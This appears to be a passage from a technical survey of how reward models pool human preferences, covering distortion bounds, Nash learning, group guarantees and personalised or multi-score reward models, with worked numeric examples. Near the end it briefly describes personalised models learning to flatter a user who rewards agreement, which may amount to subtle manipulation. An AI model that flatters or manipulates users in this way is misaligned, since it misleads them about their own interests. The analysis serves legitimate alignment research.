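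The difference also matters to anyone who wants more than a high average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone 2 points with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. They report that, in linear models of preference, one comparison per person is not enough to apply such a rule, but two are enough under mild conditions. The developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person, and pooling discards that information.

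### When the learned order is right

A reward model can still rank options correctly when people disagree. Each person's utility for an option is the average utility plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if these deviations are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option, the model ranks options by average utility, except under some unusual distributions.

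Under that condition, the chance that *a* beats *b* depends only on the gap between their averages and rises with that gap. The option with the highest average therefore has the highest win rate against every opponent, and so the highest Borda count. For example, if people differ in how much they like several explanations of photosynthesis because of small quirks of taste, and these quirks are equally large for every explanation, the pooled scores will rank the explanations correctly.

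The grant example does not meet the condition. If the information is worth 10 to some users and −1 to the rest, and the average is 1.2, the deviations from that average are 8.8 and −2.2. Hiding the information is worth 0 to everyone, so every deviation is 0.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built a small artificial test in which the condition also fails. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. For an option below 0.8, everyone's utility was the number itself. For an option of 0.8 or more, half the population got twice the number and the other half got nothing. The average utility of every option therefore equaled its number, so 0.9 was better on average than 0.7. But the Borda count is about 0.8 for option 0.7 and 0.5 for option 0.9, because half the population puts 0.9 at the bottom. The scores they fitted closely followed the Borda count rather than the average.

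A developer who pools comparisons assumes that people disagree by roughly the same amount about every answer. That seems reasonable for matters of style, but it is a poor assumption when an answer is vital to a few people and useless to the rest, as with information about disability benefits, rare diseases or a grant.

### How much average utility can be lost

A method that cannot find the best option may still find a good one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, while a distortion of 3 means that in the worst case it achieves only a third of the best achievable average utility.

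If everyone always chose the option that was better for them, nothing in the data would reveal how much they cared, and the distortion could be enormous. Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each person makes mistakes at a rate that depends on what is at stake. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and let the chance that a person picks *x* over *y* be

$$\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\bigr)$$

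The number β sets how reliably people choose what is better for them. When β = 5, someone with one point at stake chooses the better option 99.3% of the time, and someone with a tenth of a point at stake does so 62% of the time.

This makes people's mistakes informative. Dividing the points in the first version of the grant example by 10 gives low-income users 1 for seeing the information and high-income users 0.1 for not seeing it. With β = 5, high-income users choose to hide it only 62% of the time, while low-income users almost always choose to see it. Showing the information, which has the higher average, then wins a bare majority of 50.1% of all comparisons. With β = 10, people choose more reliably, and the share for showing it falls to 42%. If people never made mistakes, it would be 20%.

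The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that β is the same for everyone. In the case of Ann and Ben, one could be more decisive than the other without caring more. Gölz and colleagues rule that out, because in their model a more reliable choice always means that more is at stake. If high-income users were simply more careful raters, the comparisons would overstate how much those users had to lose.

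### A loss that no method can avoid

Even in this model, some distortion is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The bound is close to 1 when β is small and roughly β/2 when β is large. For β = 5, it is about 2.5. The paper suggests β = 4.6, at which someone picks the worst possible option over the best 1% of the time, and the bound is then 2.34.

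An example with β = 5 shows where the number comes from. Suppose 2.5% of people get 1 point from a special option and nothing from any other. The remaining 97.5% get nothing from the special option and 0.01 points from each of the others. The small group almost always chooses the special option, while everyone else chooses it slightly less than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every option wins 50% of its comparisons against every other.

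The special option has an average value of about 0.025, two and a half times that of each other option (about 0.01). But the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others, so a method that relies on them has to guess among a thousand options and will almost certainly miss it.

The effects cancel because the logistic curve flattens out. Raising a person's stake from 0 to 0.01 adds 1.25 percentage points to their chance of choosing correctly. A hundred such increases would add 125 points if the curve were straight, but raising the stake from 0 to 1 adds only 49. Someone with a full point at stake therefore affects the win rate as much as about 40 people with 0.01 each, although together they have only 0.4 of a point at stake.

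If each person makes several comparisons, a method might be able to detect that the same few people keep choosing the special option. But the bound still holds for methods that give very little probability to an option that loses to every other option by a majority. Most voting rules that people consider reasonable do this, and so does RLHF.

### Where RLHF does worse

Ordinary RLHF does not reach the best possible guarantee. If training could move a system all the way to the highest-scoring option, its distortion would be at most the square of the unavoidable bound. That square is 6.4 when β = 5. Gölz and colleagues also prove that this distortion always exceeds the unavoidable bound if there are at least three options, and that for large β it is at least about β, or twice the unavoidable bound.

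In practice developers penalise a system for moving too far from its starting point, and this can make the result much worse. Take β = 5 and three answers, with these utilities:

| | 97.5% of people | 2.5% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Answer C | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |

Suppose almost all the comparisons involve C, but the starting model almost never writes C, and the penalty is strong enough to stop it from learning to. Training can only move it between A and B. People choose A over C 3.0% of the time and B over C 3.1% of the time, so the reward model gives B the slightly higher score and the system learns to write B. People who compared A with B directly would choose A 71% of the time, but that pair is too rare to affect the fit. The system ends up with an eighth of the average utility it could have had. In a similar example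 with β = 10, that fraction can be less than a six-hundredth. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case gets exponentially worse as β increases.

The example relies on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. A developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own answers avoids this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case, which is probably more common.

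They also show that the distortion has no limit if the two options in a pair are not drawn independently of each other. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous AI systems. The leaderboard fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and shows new and highly ranked systems more often. In principle, the top system could be far less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, though they do not claim to have found such a case.

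### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024 called Nash learning from human feedback, which uses win rates directly and never gives an answer a score of its own. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a preference model on people's comparisons. It takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first.
2. Two copies of the language model answer the same prompt. Each copy's payoff is the estimated chance that people prefer its answer, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
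3. Training adjusts each copy to do better against the other, and repeats this many times.
4. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither copy can do better by changing how it answers.

The game is symmetric, so a model that plays against a copy of itself wins exactly half the time. At equilibrium, if we ignore the penalty, no other way of answering can beat the trained model more often than that. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, point out that this replaces the aim of maximising a hidden utility with that of never losing on average to any alternative. They also report that some methods guarantee this only for an average of all the models produced during training, while others guarantee it for the final model.

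The Nash equilibrium is often a mixture of answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a library to a pool, 70% prefer the pool to a park, and 60% prefer the park to the library. The pool has the highest Borda count, winning 55% of its comparisons, so a system trained on a single score would always recommend it, although 60% of people prefer the library to the pool. At the Nash equilibrium, the system recommends the library half the time, and the pool and the park a quarter of the time each. This mixture wins half the time against each of the three.

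Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion possible in their model, about 2.5 when β = 5, and keeps it however the developer chooses the pairs or limits drift. Their proof uses a bound on win rates. Writing *U* for average utility, any two options or mixtures *x* and *y* satisfy

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(x) - \bigl(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\bigr)\,U(y)$$

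Let *x* be the mixture that Nash learning finds and *y* the best mixture within the same limit on drift. The left-hand side cannot be negative, because *x* wins at least half the time against *y*. With β = 5 this gives 1.25 *U*(*x*) ≥ 0.493 *U*(*y*), so *U*(*y*) is at most 2.53 times *U*(*x*). The proof for RLHF has to use the bound twice, which squares the factor, because the highest-scoring option is only known to do well against the options as a whole.

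In the example with answers A, B and C, Nash learning would choose A, because it compares A with B directly. It would also choose the hike over both museums. But it would not help the low-income students if each person reliably chose the answer that was better for them. With only two options, the equilibrium is the one that wins more than half of the comparisons, and hiding the information wins 80%.

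### When everyone agrees and the model does not

Distortion measures how much utility a method loses. Social choice theorists also judge methods by axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable method should meet. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score.

If everyone prefers one answer to another, a Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each answer ranks the preferred answer higher. This is because the preferred answer also wins at least as often against every third answer, which gives it the higher Borda count. But real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters so that they can score answers nobody has compared. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. As Halpern and colleagues describe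 the result, the fit can then reverse a preference that everyone shares. This can happen with a wide family of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose a reward model can use only an answer's length. Everyone prefers a 200-word answer to a 20-word one and to a 210-word version that repeats itself. The model needs a positive weight on length to fit the first preference, where the lengths differ most, so it scores the repetitive version highest. Since everyone agrees, this error comes entirely from the limits of the model.

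A developer could add a feature for repetition. Large neural networks learn their own features, which makes such a simple failure less likely, but Halpern and colleagues cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the result to richer reward models. Perfect agreement is rare in practice, but the result shows that the Borda theorem describes an ideal fit, and that a trained model may lack even the good properties of the Borda count.

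### Guarantees for groups

The guarantee for Nash learning covers only the population as a whole, so a minority can have a bad outcome even when the average is high. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups that the developer names in advance, such as age groups or users with low incomes. Their method can give different users different answers, and it compares each group's average utility with what the best single mixture of answers would give that group.

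The developer could run Nash learning separately for each group if no user belonged to more than one, but people belong to several. With 20 groups, there could be over a million combinations of memberships, most with too few people to learn from. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mixture of answers and one weight for each group. A user gets a weighted blend of the mixtures for all the groups she belongs to. After she compares two answers, the method updates the mixture and weight of each of those groups.

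With enough data, every group's distortion is at most the bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group is 1% of users, the total number of comparisons required is roughly ten times what it would be if that group were 10%.

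The guarantee is much better for groups whose members want the same thing. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the system to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the grant example, low-income users would see the information and the others would not. But the developer must have thought to group users by income, and must know which users have low incomes both during training and afterwards. The method doesn't help people who share a need that nobody anticipated.

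### How far the bounds describe real systems

The worst-case example behind the unavoidable bound requires a small minority's strong preference to cancel a large majority's weak one in every pair. Real populations are unlikely to be this finely balanced, so typical losses are probably smaller.

The experiments by Brodkey and colleagues point the same way. The researchers treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They then measured the distortion in six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method. In this test, the simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a case in which the theoretical bound is infinite. In another test, with β = 4, the worst group's distortion under their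 method was 1.09, while the bound is about 2.07.

Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, which was better for the worst-off group than Nash learning. Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several of the groups. The grant example has the same problem, but missing out on money for college is a much greater loss than getting a coffee one likes a little less. The stakes over coffee are low and fairly even, so the figures may be higher in other areas where AI systems give advice.

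The theorems also leave out much of how companies train their systems. They treat one prompt at a time, while a real reward model must generalise across prompts. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects first take a majority vote among raters and train only on the winner. This treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, and an ideal fit then ranks answers by how many others they beat by a majority, not by Borda count. Majority voting would put the hike first in the Saturday example, but it would still hide the information in the grant example.

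Some context that theory treats as hidden from the reward model is available to it in practice. If a student writes that her family cannot afford tuition, the prompt reveals her financial situation, and a reward model can learn that such students want to hear about grants. Many assistants also keep custom instructions and memories of earlier conversations, which can provide similar context. The students most at risk of not hearing about grants are those who don't mention money, perhaps because they don't know that aid exists.

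Measuring the distortion of a deployed assistant would require knowing how much its answers are worth to different users, which comparisons don't show. A developer could get a rough estimate by asking a sample of users to rate answers as well as compare them, and checking the results separately for groups that might have unusual needs. Even imprecise ratings could reveal a case like the grant, where one user in five gains ten times as much as each of the others loses.

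## Whether richer reward models keep what one score loses

Developers can change what a reward model returns, what it receives, or how many reward models they train. A model that returned a range of scores for each answer could show where people disagree. A model that also received a person's earlier choices could score answers for that person. Researchers have proposed several such changes and tested some much more thoroughly than others.

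### A range of scores for each answer

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores. The distribution should cover the scores that different people would give the answer, or that the same people would give it under different instructions. In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer and treats the scores as normally distributed. The chance that someone prefers *a* to *b* is then

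$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. As with the Bradley–Terry model, training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose *a*'s mean is 1 higher than *b*'s. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that people prefer *a* 92% of the time. If *a*'s standard deviation rises to 3 and *b*'s stays at 0.5, the prediction falls to 63%, because many people would score *a* far below its mean.

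A categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It can represent an audience in which half the people love a joke and half hate it, which a single bell curve cannot.

The distributions also give a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means:

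$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within answers}}$$

On Anthropic's comparisons, *r*² in the mean-and-variance version was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. This drop would be expected if the model had detected that raters were answering two different questions. The categorical version showed the same pattern with lower values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. Since 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other, *r*² values are informative only when compared within a version.

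Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested whether the extra information could make a reward model safer. They scored answers in two ways, by the average of each answer's distribution and, more cautiously, by its bottom 1%. All the models in this table learned from both kinds of comparison.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
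| Mean-and-variance, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from cautiously scoring each answer by the bottom of its distribution, since both new models did worse than the standard one when they used averages. Caution helps here because a harmful answer that follows instructions scores well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness, so its distribution includes low scores. The experiment measured only which answers the reward models scored higher and did not train a chatbot on those scores.

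Judging answers cautiously, by the bottom 1% of their estimated scores, would not help the students who need to hear about a grant. Suppose hiding the information is worth 0 to everyone and wins 80% of comparisons. To fit that rate, the mean-and-variance model must put the mean value of showing it 0.84 standard deviations below zero, even if the true average is 1.2. The bottom 1% is lower still, because it reflects the people who find the information a nuisance. The width of the distribution does not show whether a disputed answer is dangerous or vital to a minority.

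Distributional preference learning thus detects some individual differences without recording who differs or why. A lot of later research has also tried to act on these differences. Of the 38 aims Wu and Bodhwani identify in 29 papers on representing disagreement, 18 are to match how often a population gives each answer, 16 are to follow a particular perspective, and 4 are to cover the range of views people hold.

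### A score for each quality

A reward model can also score helpfulness and safety separately, which preserves qualitative differences between answers whose totals are equal. But if a developer adds the scores using fixed weights, the total can still miss a balanced compromise, as in the earlier example of the day of achievement and rest.

Suppose someone asks about taking two medicines together, and the assistant has three possible answers. The last three columns give each answer's total as the weight on helpfulness rises.

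| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | 30% weight | 50% weight | 70% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives doses without a warning | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | **5** | **6.6** |
| Refuses to discuss it | 1 | 9 | **6.6** | **5** | 3.4 |
| Explains the danger and asks what she has taken | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No weights select the third answer, although it is the only one that reaches a minimum of 3 on each quality.

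If only averages matter, the fixed weights miss nothing useful. A system that gave doses half the time and refused half the time would average 5 on both qualities, which is better than 4. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that fixed weights can recover every best compromise when the compromises form a convex front, one without inward dents. Allowing random mixtures fills in the dents. But refusing one person does not protect another who gets doses without a warning, so fixed weights are a poor choice when each answer has to be acceptable by itself.

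Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, similarly object that a high score on one quality can hide a serious violation on another, as in the last column of the table. They recommend separate scores, with hard limits where one priority must not be sacrificed for another. They sometimes present the hidden violation as a fault of all scalar rewards, but a scalar equal to the smaller of the two scores would avoid it.

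They also wrote 91 difficult prompts in which objectives conflicted, people could reasonably disagree, or essential information was missing. They collected 364 answers from four AI systems. By their standard, only 13.7% of the answers handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. In some failures, the system seemed cautious but never asked whether the user had authority to make the request. The pilot shows that an answer can seem acceptable while ignoring a conflict, but it included no comparison with systems trained on separate scores, so it does not show that a single reward caused the failures.

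### When comparisons reveal several scores

Rating every quality separately takes more work than choosing the better answer. Drago and colleagues therefore ask whether a reward model can recover several scores from overall comparisons. Their main change is to let people say that two options are incomparable, in addition to saying that one is better or that they are equal. They treat the "incomparable" replies, which Christiano and colleagues discarded, as evidence that objectives conflict.

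With two qualities, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the first option's advantages over the second on each. The model gives every possible reply a score:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γ\|*d*₁ − *d*₂\|/√2 + β |

The chance of each reply is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four replies. α and β reflect how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ reflects how sensitive they are to conflict. For example, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the person prefers the first option 73% of the time if it is better by 2 on both qualities. If it is better by 2 on one and worse by 2 on the other, they call the options incomparable 82% of the time. If the options match on both qualities, "equal" is the most likely reply, at 35%.

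In this model, a choice between "first" and "second" depends only on the total advantage. The "incomparable" replies add information about how unevenly that advantage is spread. Drago and colleagues prove that with two qualities, sufficiently varied comparisons determine both scores, except for which score is which and the size of the conflict between them. The total can always be recovered.

With three or more qualities, the individual scores can no longer be recovered, because infinitely many sets of scores fit the data equally well. For example, advantages of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same total and the same spread, so they produce the same replies. Yet the first option wins on one quality and loses on two, while the second wins on one, loses on one and ties on one.

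The result also assumes that the developer knows the number of qualities and has a suitable list of features from which each quality's score is a weighted sum. Drago and colleagues consider only cases where people call options incomparable because of a real conflict between objectives, though they recognise that people may also do so because a request is ambiguous or the information is incomplete. A tired rater who keeps calling options incomparable would therefore make the model infer conflicts that do not exist.

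### A score for each person

Individual difference is the loss that personalised reward models address most directly. A common form is

$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, φ a list of the answer's features and θ person *i*'s weights on them. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Suppose one answer has 3 units of warmth and 1 of brevity, and another has 1 of warmth and 4 of brevity. If Ann's weights are 2 for warmth and 1 for brevity, she scores the answers 7 and 6. If Ben's are 1 and 2, he scores them 5 and 9. Ann and Ben share a list of features, so a developer needs to learn only a few weights for each of them.

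In 2024 Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed a related method called variational preference learning. It infers a short code (a latent variable) that summarises a person's comparisons, and gives the code to the reward model along with the options. Training requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person. The method can fail if the reward model learns to ignore the code, because it then gives each option the same score for everyone.

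Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, developed a method that can work without identities. Its main steps are:

1. A network learns to summarise each option, such as a robot's movements, as a list of features.
2. For every comparison, the method subtracts the rejected option's features from the chosen option's.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction and its opposite becomes a possible taste.
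4. A new user compares some pairs of options. The method gives more weight to the directions that better predict her choices.

The tests used driving and robot-control tasks with simulated users, each of whom cared about one objective, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. The table shows how accurately each method predicted comparisons it had not seen. Random guessing would be right half the time.

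| Task | One reward model | Variational preference learning | New method, no identities | New method, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching one of four targets | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Walking robot | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot, four jobs | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

The single model did little better than guessing when users wanted entirely different targets or kitchen tasks. After 30 comparisons from a user whose objective no one in the training data had held, the method without identities was right 78% of the time in driving and 94% in reaching. Variational preference learning was right about 42% of the time in both.

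A reward can rank most recorded behaviour correctly and still be a poor basis for training a robot. Kalra and colleagues trained the kitchen robot on the personalised rewards and measured how often it did the job its user wanted. With four possible jobs, it succeeded 66.1% of the time if training had used identities and 4.6% if it had not, although the predictions without identities were 72% accurate. Even with only two jobs, the robot succeeded 33% of the time when the predictions were 90% accurate.

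These experiments show what is possible when people's goals are distinct and fixed. They don't show how many comparisons a real person would need to give when judging answers in conversation, when she may weigh many qualities at once and make the same choice again only some of the time.

### Learning from examples on the spot

A personalised model can also take a person's comparisons as input and adapt to them without further training (in-context learning). This could help when preferences change, since newer comparisons can replace older ones, but the developer still has to decide when to drop the old ones. If Maria preferred law in 15 comparisons last year and music in 15 this year, a model that averages all 30 will score law and music equally.

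Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) proved in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that one simple model of this kind can remain wrong however many examples it receives. Suppose, for example, that every comparison is between an answer with a joke and one without. Someone who puts a weight of 1 on jokes chooses the joke 73% of the time, and someone with a weight of 3 chooses it 95% of the time. The model counts +1 for each choice of the joke and −1 for each choice against it, so with more examples the two people's averages approach 0.46 and 0.91. To estimate each person's weight, it multiplies their average by a fixed number learned in training. That number has to be 2.16 for the model to be right about the first person, but this gives the second person a weight of only 1.96. The model would then predict that she chooses the joke 88% of the time instead of 95%.

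Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices make accurate adaptation impossible even for expressive models, but their proof covers only a one-layer network limited to applying a fixed linear rule to the average. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would recover the weight of 3 from the 95% rate, so the choices contain the information that this network cannot extract.

They address this by recording how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They report that response times made adaptation more robust on both artificial data and records of human decisions. Response times may be harder to interpret for long answers, because a slow choice can come from slow reading as well as indecision.

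### Several reward models for one population

A developer who does not know each user's tastes can still train several reward models to represent the population. In 2025 Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira proposed making such a set of models pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of answers, the share of models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who do. They proved that even a small set can represent a varied population accurately.

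In the Saturday example, 60% of people rank a hike first, a quiet museum second and a busy museum last, while the other 40% rank the quiet museum first and the hike last. Five reward models can together match the choice rates for every pair exactly if three have the first ranking and two have the second. The single Bradley–Terry model did not match them. A system could pick one of the five models at random for each user, and would then recommend the hike 60% of the time.

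That procedure represents the population well but serves individuals rather badly. A user would get her favourite with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, because the draw ignores what she wants. Always recommending the hike would please 60% of users. The set of models is more useful if the system shows the user both options, or asks her a question and chooses a model that suits her.

A model can also predict overall shares correctly while making large errors about groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses A 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still correctly predicts that half of all choices favour A.

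MaxMin-RLHF, introduced by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, sorts preference data into groups, learns a reward for each, and trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. This prevents a majority from outweighing a minority just because it is larger.

Like maximin, the rule depends on how well off each group is, which comparisons within the groups cannot determine. Suppose showing students information about a grant scores 10 for those with low incomes and −1 for the rest, while hiding it scores 0 for both groups. The lowest score is −1 if the system shows the information and 0 if it hides it, so under the rule the system hides it. Now suppose low-income students start at 20 and the others at 60. Showing the information produces scores of 30 and 59, and hiding it leaves them at 20 and 60, so the system shows it. Both sets of scores fit the same choices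 within each group. A developer who wants to help the worst-off group therefore needs evidence about people's circumstances as well as their preferences.

### Values in words

Numbers of any kind leave out people's reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. More scores would predict her choices better but would not show which reason she had. A description in words might, so using one could address both the quality of preferences and their change over time.

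Edelman and colleagues argue that writing down principles is not enough either. A system instructed to be helpful might answer a student's take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions, and the word "helpful" does not determine which is right. People asked for their values may also offer political slogans. Edelman and colleagues therefore call for "thick" models of value, which record what a value is for, how it relates to other values, and what would count as an improvement on it.

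Moral graph elicitation, an existing method, uses interviews about a specific decision, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants describe what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, for example whether it is kind or supportive. Asking which outcome they prefer would instead divide them along familiar lines. A criterion counts as a value only if it matters as more than a means to something else.

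Having a language model interview people about their values may reveal agreement that comparisons of outcomes miss. It may also obscure disagreement, since two people can both want a kind reply and differ over which reply is kind. There is also some risk that the model suggests the values it records. Edelman and colleagues warn of this risk in other systems that learn values through conversation, and they acknowledge that thick models of value remain mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

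There is more experimental evidence on generative reward models, which write critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these critiques with human-written ones. They found that flawed critiques accompanied 20–30% of correct choices even in strong models, and 44% in one smaller model. In one example, a model compared two messages comforting a friend who had lost his job and chose the more upbeat one. The human critic objected that this message dismissed the friend's feelings.

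To improve the reasoning, Wang and colleagues reward a model for giving the human critic's main arguments as well as for making the right choice:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if only the choice is right}\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the choice is right and the critiques are similar enough}\end{cases}$$

λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the size of the bonus. The similarity measure penalises both missing and extra arguments. If the person makes two points and the model makes three, and only one matches, the similarity is 0.4, below the required 0.5. Human critiques are expensive, so another model learns to predict this reward for comparisons that lack them.

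Reward models trained with critiques chose the better answer more often than those trained on choices alone. But the critiques come from particular people, so a model trained to reproduce them may learn one group's reasons along with its preferences.

### The choice at the end

Spizzirri's objection to keeping objectives separate applies to all these fixes. An assistant that must give one answer still needs a way to turn the range of scores, the separate qualities, the several reward models or the written critique into a single choice.

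The objection is right about the final choice, but the extra information may still be useful because the best rule may depend on the situation. A developer needs separate scores to apply a safety limit to medical questions but not to poems, or to change the weights when circumstances change. Separate scores also let others inspect and challenge trade-offs that, as Halpern and colleagues pointed out, are hidden in a single fitted reward.

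The final rule for combining reward models can also undo what the richer model preserved. Suppose three reward models favour a hike, a museum and a park, and each has a third of the influence. If someone splits the museum model into one for quiet visits and one for busy visits, equal weights give museums half the influence, though nobody's opinion has changed. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the result of equal weighting depends on how one defines the components. Weights based on population shares avoid the problem if the models correspond to real, separate groups, but estimating those shares requires evidence about the people.

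Personalisation avoids some of these choices. If Ann and Ben can have different answers, no one needs to compare her gain with his loss. That works for the tone of an email, but not for a public library's rules or a request whose answer could harm someone else. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalisation from pluralism because a system can suit each user well and still not represent the range of views in a population.

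### Finding types of people in anonymous data

Another objection is that single anonymous comparisons may not contain enough information to distinguish types of people. In the earlier example of two towns, every pair of answers splits evenly in both, but one town is divided between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and the other between A, C, B and B, C, A. A pairwise-calibrated set of reward models built from the first town's rankings would match the second town's comparisons perfectly, but none of them would rank B last, as half the people in the second town do.

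Linking just two comparisons from each person would distinguish the two towns, but collecting more single comparisons anonymously would not. Suppose everyone compares A with B and B with C. In the first town, every person prefers B in exactly one of the two comparisons. In the second, half the people prefer B in both and the rest prefer it in neither. To see this difference, the developer needs only a code that shows which comparisons came from the same person, not anyone's name. These codes still reduce privacy, because a long record of someone's choices may reveal who they are.

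Kalra and colleagues' method adapted to individuals without any identities in the training data, which seems to answer the objection, but it does not find types of people in the way the objection requires. Reversing a choice reverses the difference between the chosen and rejected options' features but keeps it on the same line. Suppose half of one population loves jokes and half hates them, and everyone in another population chooses at random. If both compare the same answers, the method's principal component analysis will find the same directions in both, because choices for and against jokes balance out. The method learns mainly how the answers vary, and a new user's own comparisons then show which variations she cares about.

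This is a good reply if the aim is to personalise, because the system never needs to know what share of the population likes jokes. It does not help a developer who wants to represent everyone in a shared answer or find the group that is worst off. The kitchen robot's low success rate without identities suggests that knowing who chose what can still matter for personalisation.

Even with linked comparisons, people whose choices cluster together need not belong to the same social group or share lasting values. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking that inferred types remain stable when the data are resampled, and that they predict answers to new questions better than simple descriptions of people. They also recommend asking people whether the labels fit. A cluster labelled "traditional", for example, may contain people who just prefer formal prose.

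### Fixing or flattering present tastes

A model that predicts Maria's choices accurately can still serve her badly. Suppose it learned her tastes before she took music lessons. It would score opera low and recommend films, so she might never hear enough opera to enjoy it. Her later choices would be mostly between films and would seem to confirm the model's estimate. A pooled model might have recommended an opera just because other people liked it.

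Personalisation can also strengthen flattery. If one user rewards an assistant for agreeing with him and most others dislike that, a pooled model partly dilutes his preference, while a personal model learns it in full. Edelman and colleagues note that it can be hard to distinguish preferences a user would have reported unprompted from suggestions he has merely accepted, so his satisfaction may reflect good service or subtle manipulation.

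Recent comparisons help a system keep up with changes in taste, but they do not show whether a change was good for the person. A system that updated quickly would adapt to Bob's new belief in conspiracy theories as readily as to Maria's new taste for opera. A written description of Bob's values could help if it recorded that he cares about knowing the truth, since the system could then check his new beliefs against that aim. The description would have to date from before the system influenced him, and he would need a way to revise it when he has really changed his mind.

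A developer can get some protection from ordinary comparisons by recording when each one took place, sometimes showing answers the personal model would not have chosen, and repeating old questions after a delay. If Maria can also see the weights the system has inferred, she can correct them. For example, she might tell it that she watches films because she is tired in the evenings, and that she would like to hear more opera at weekends.
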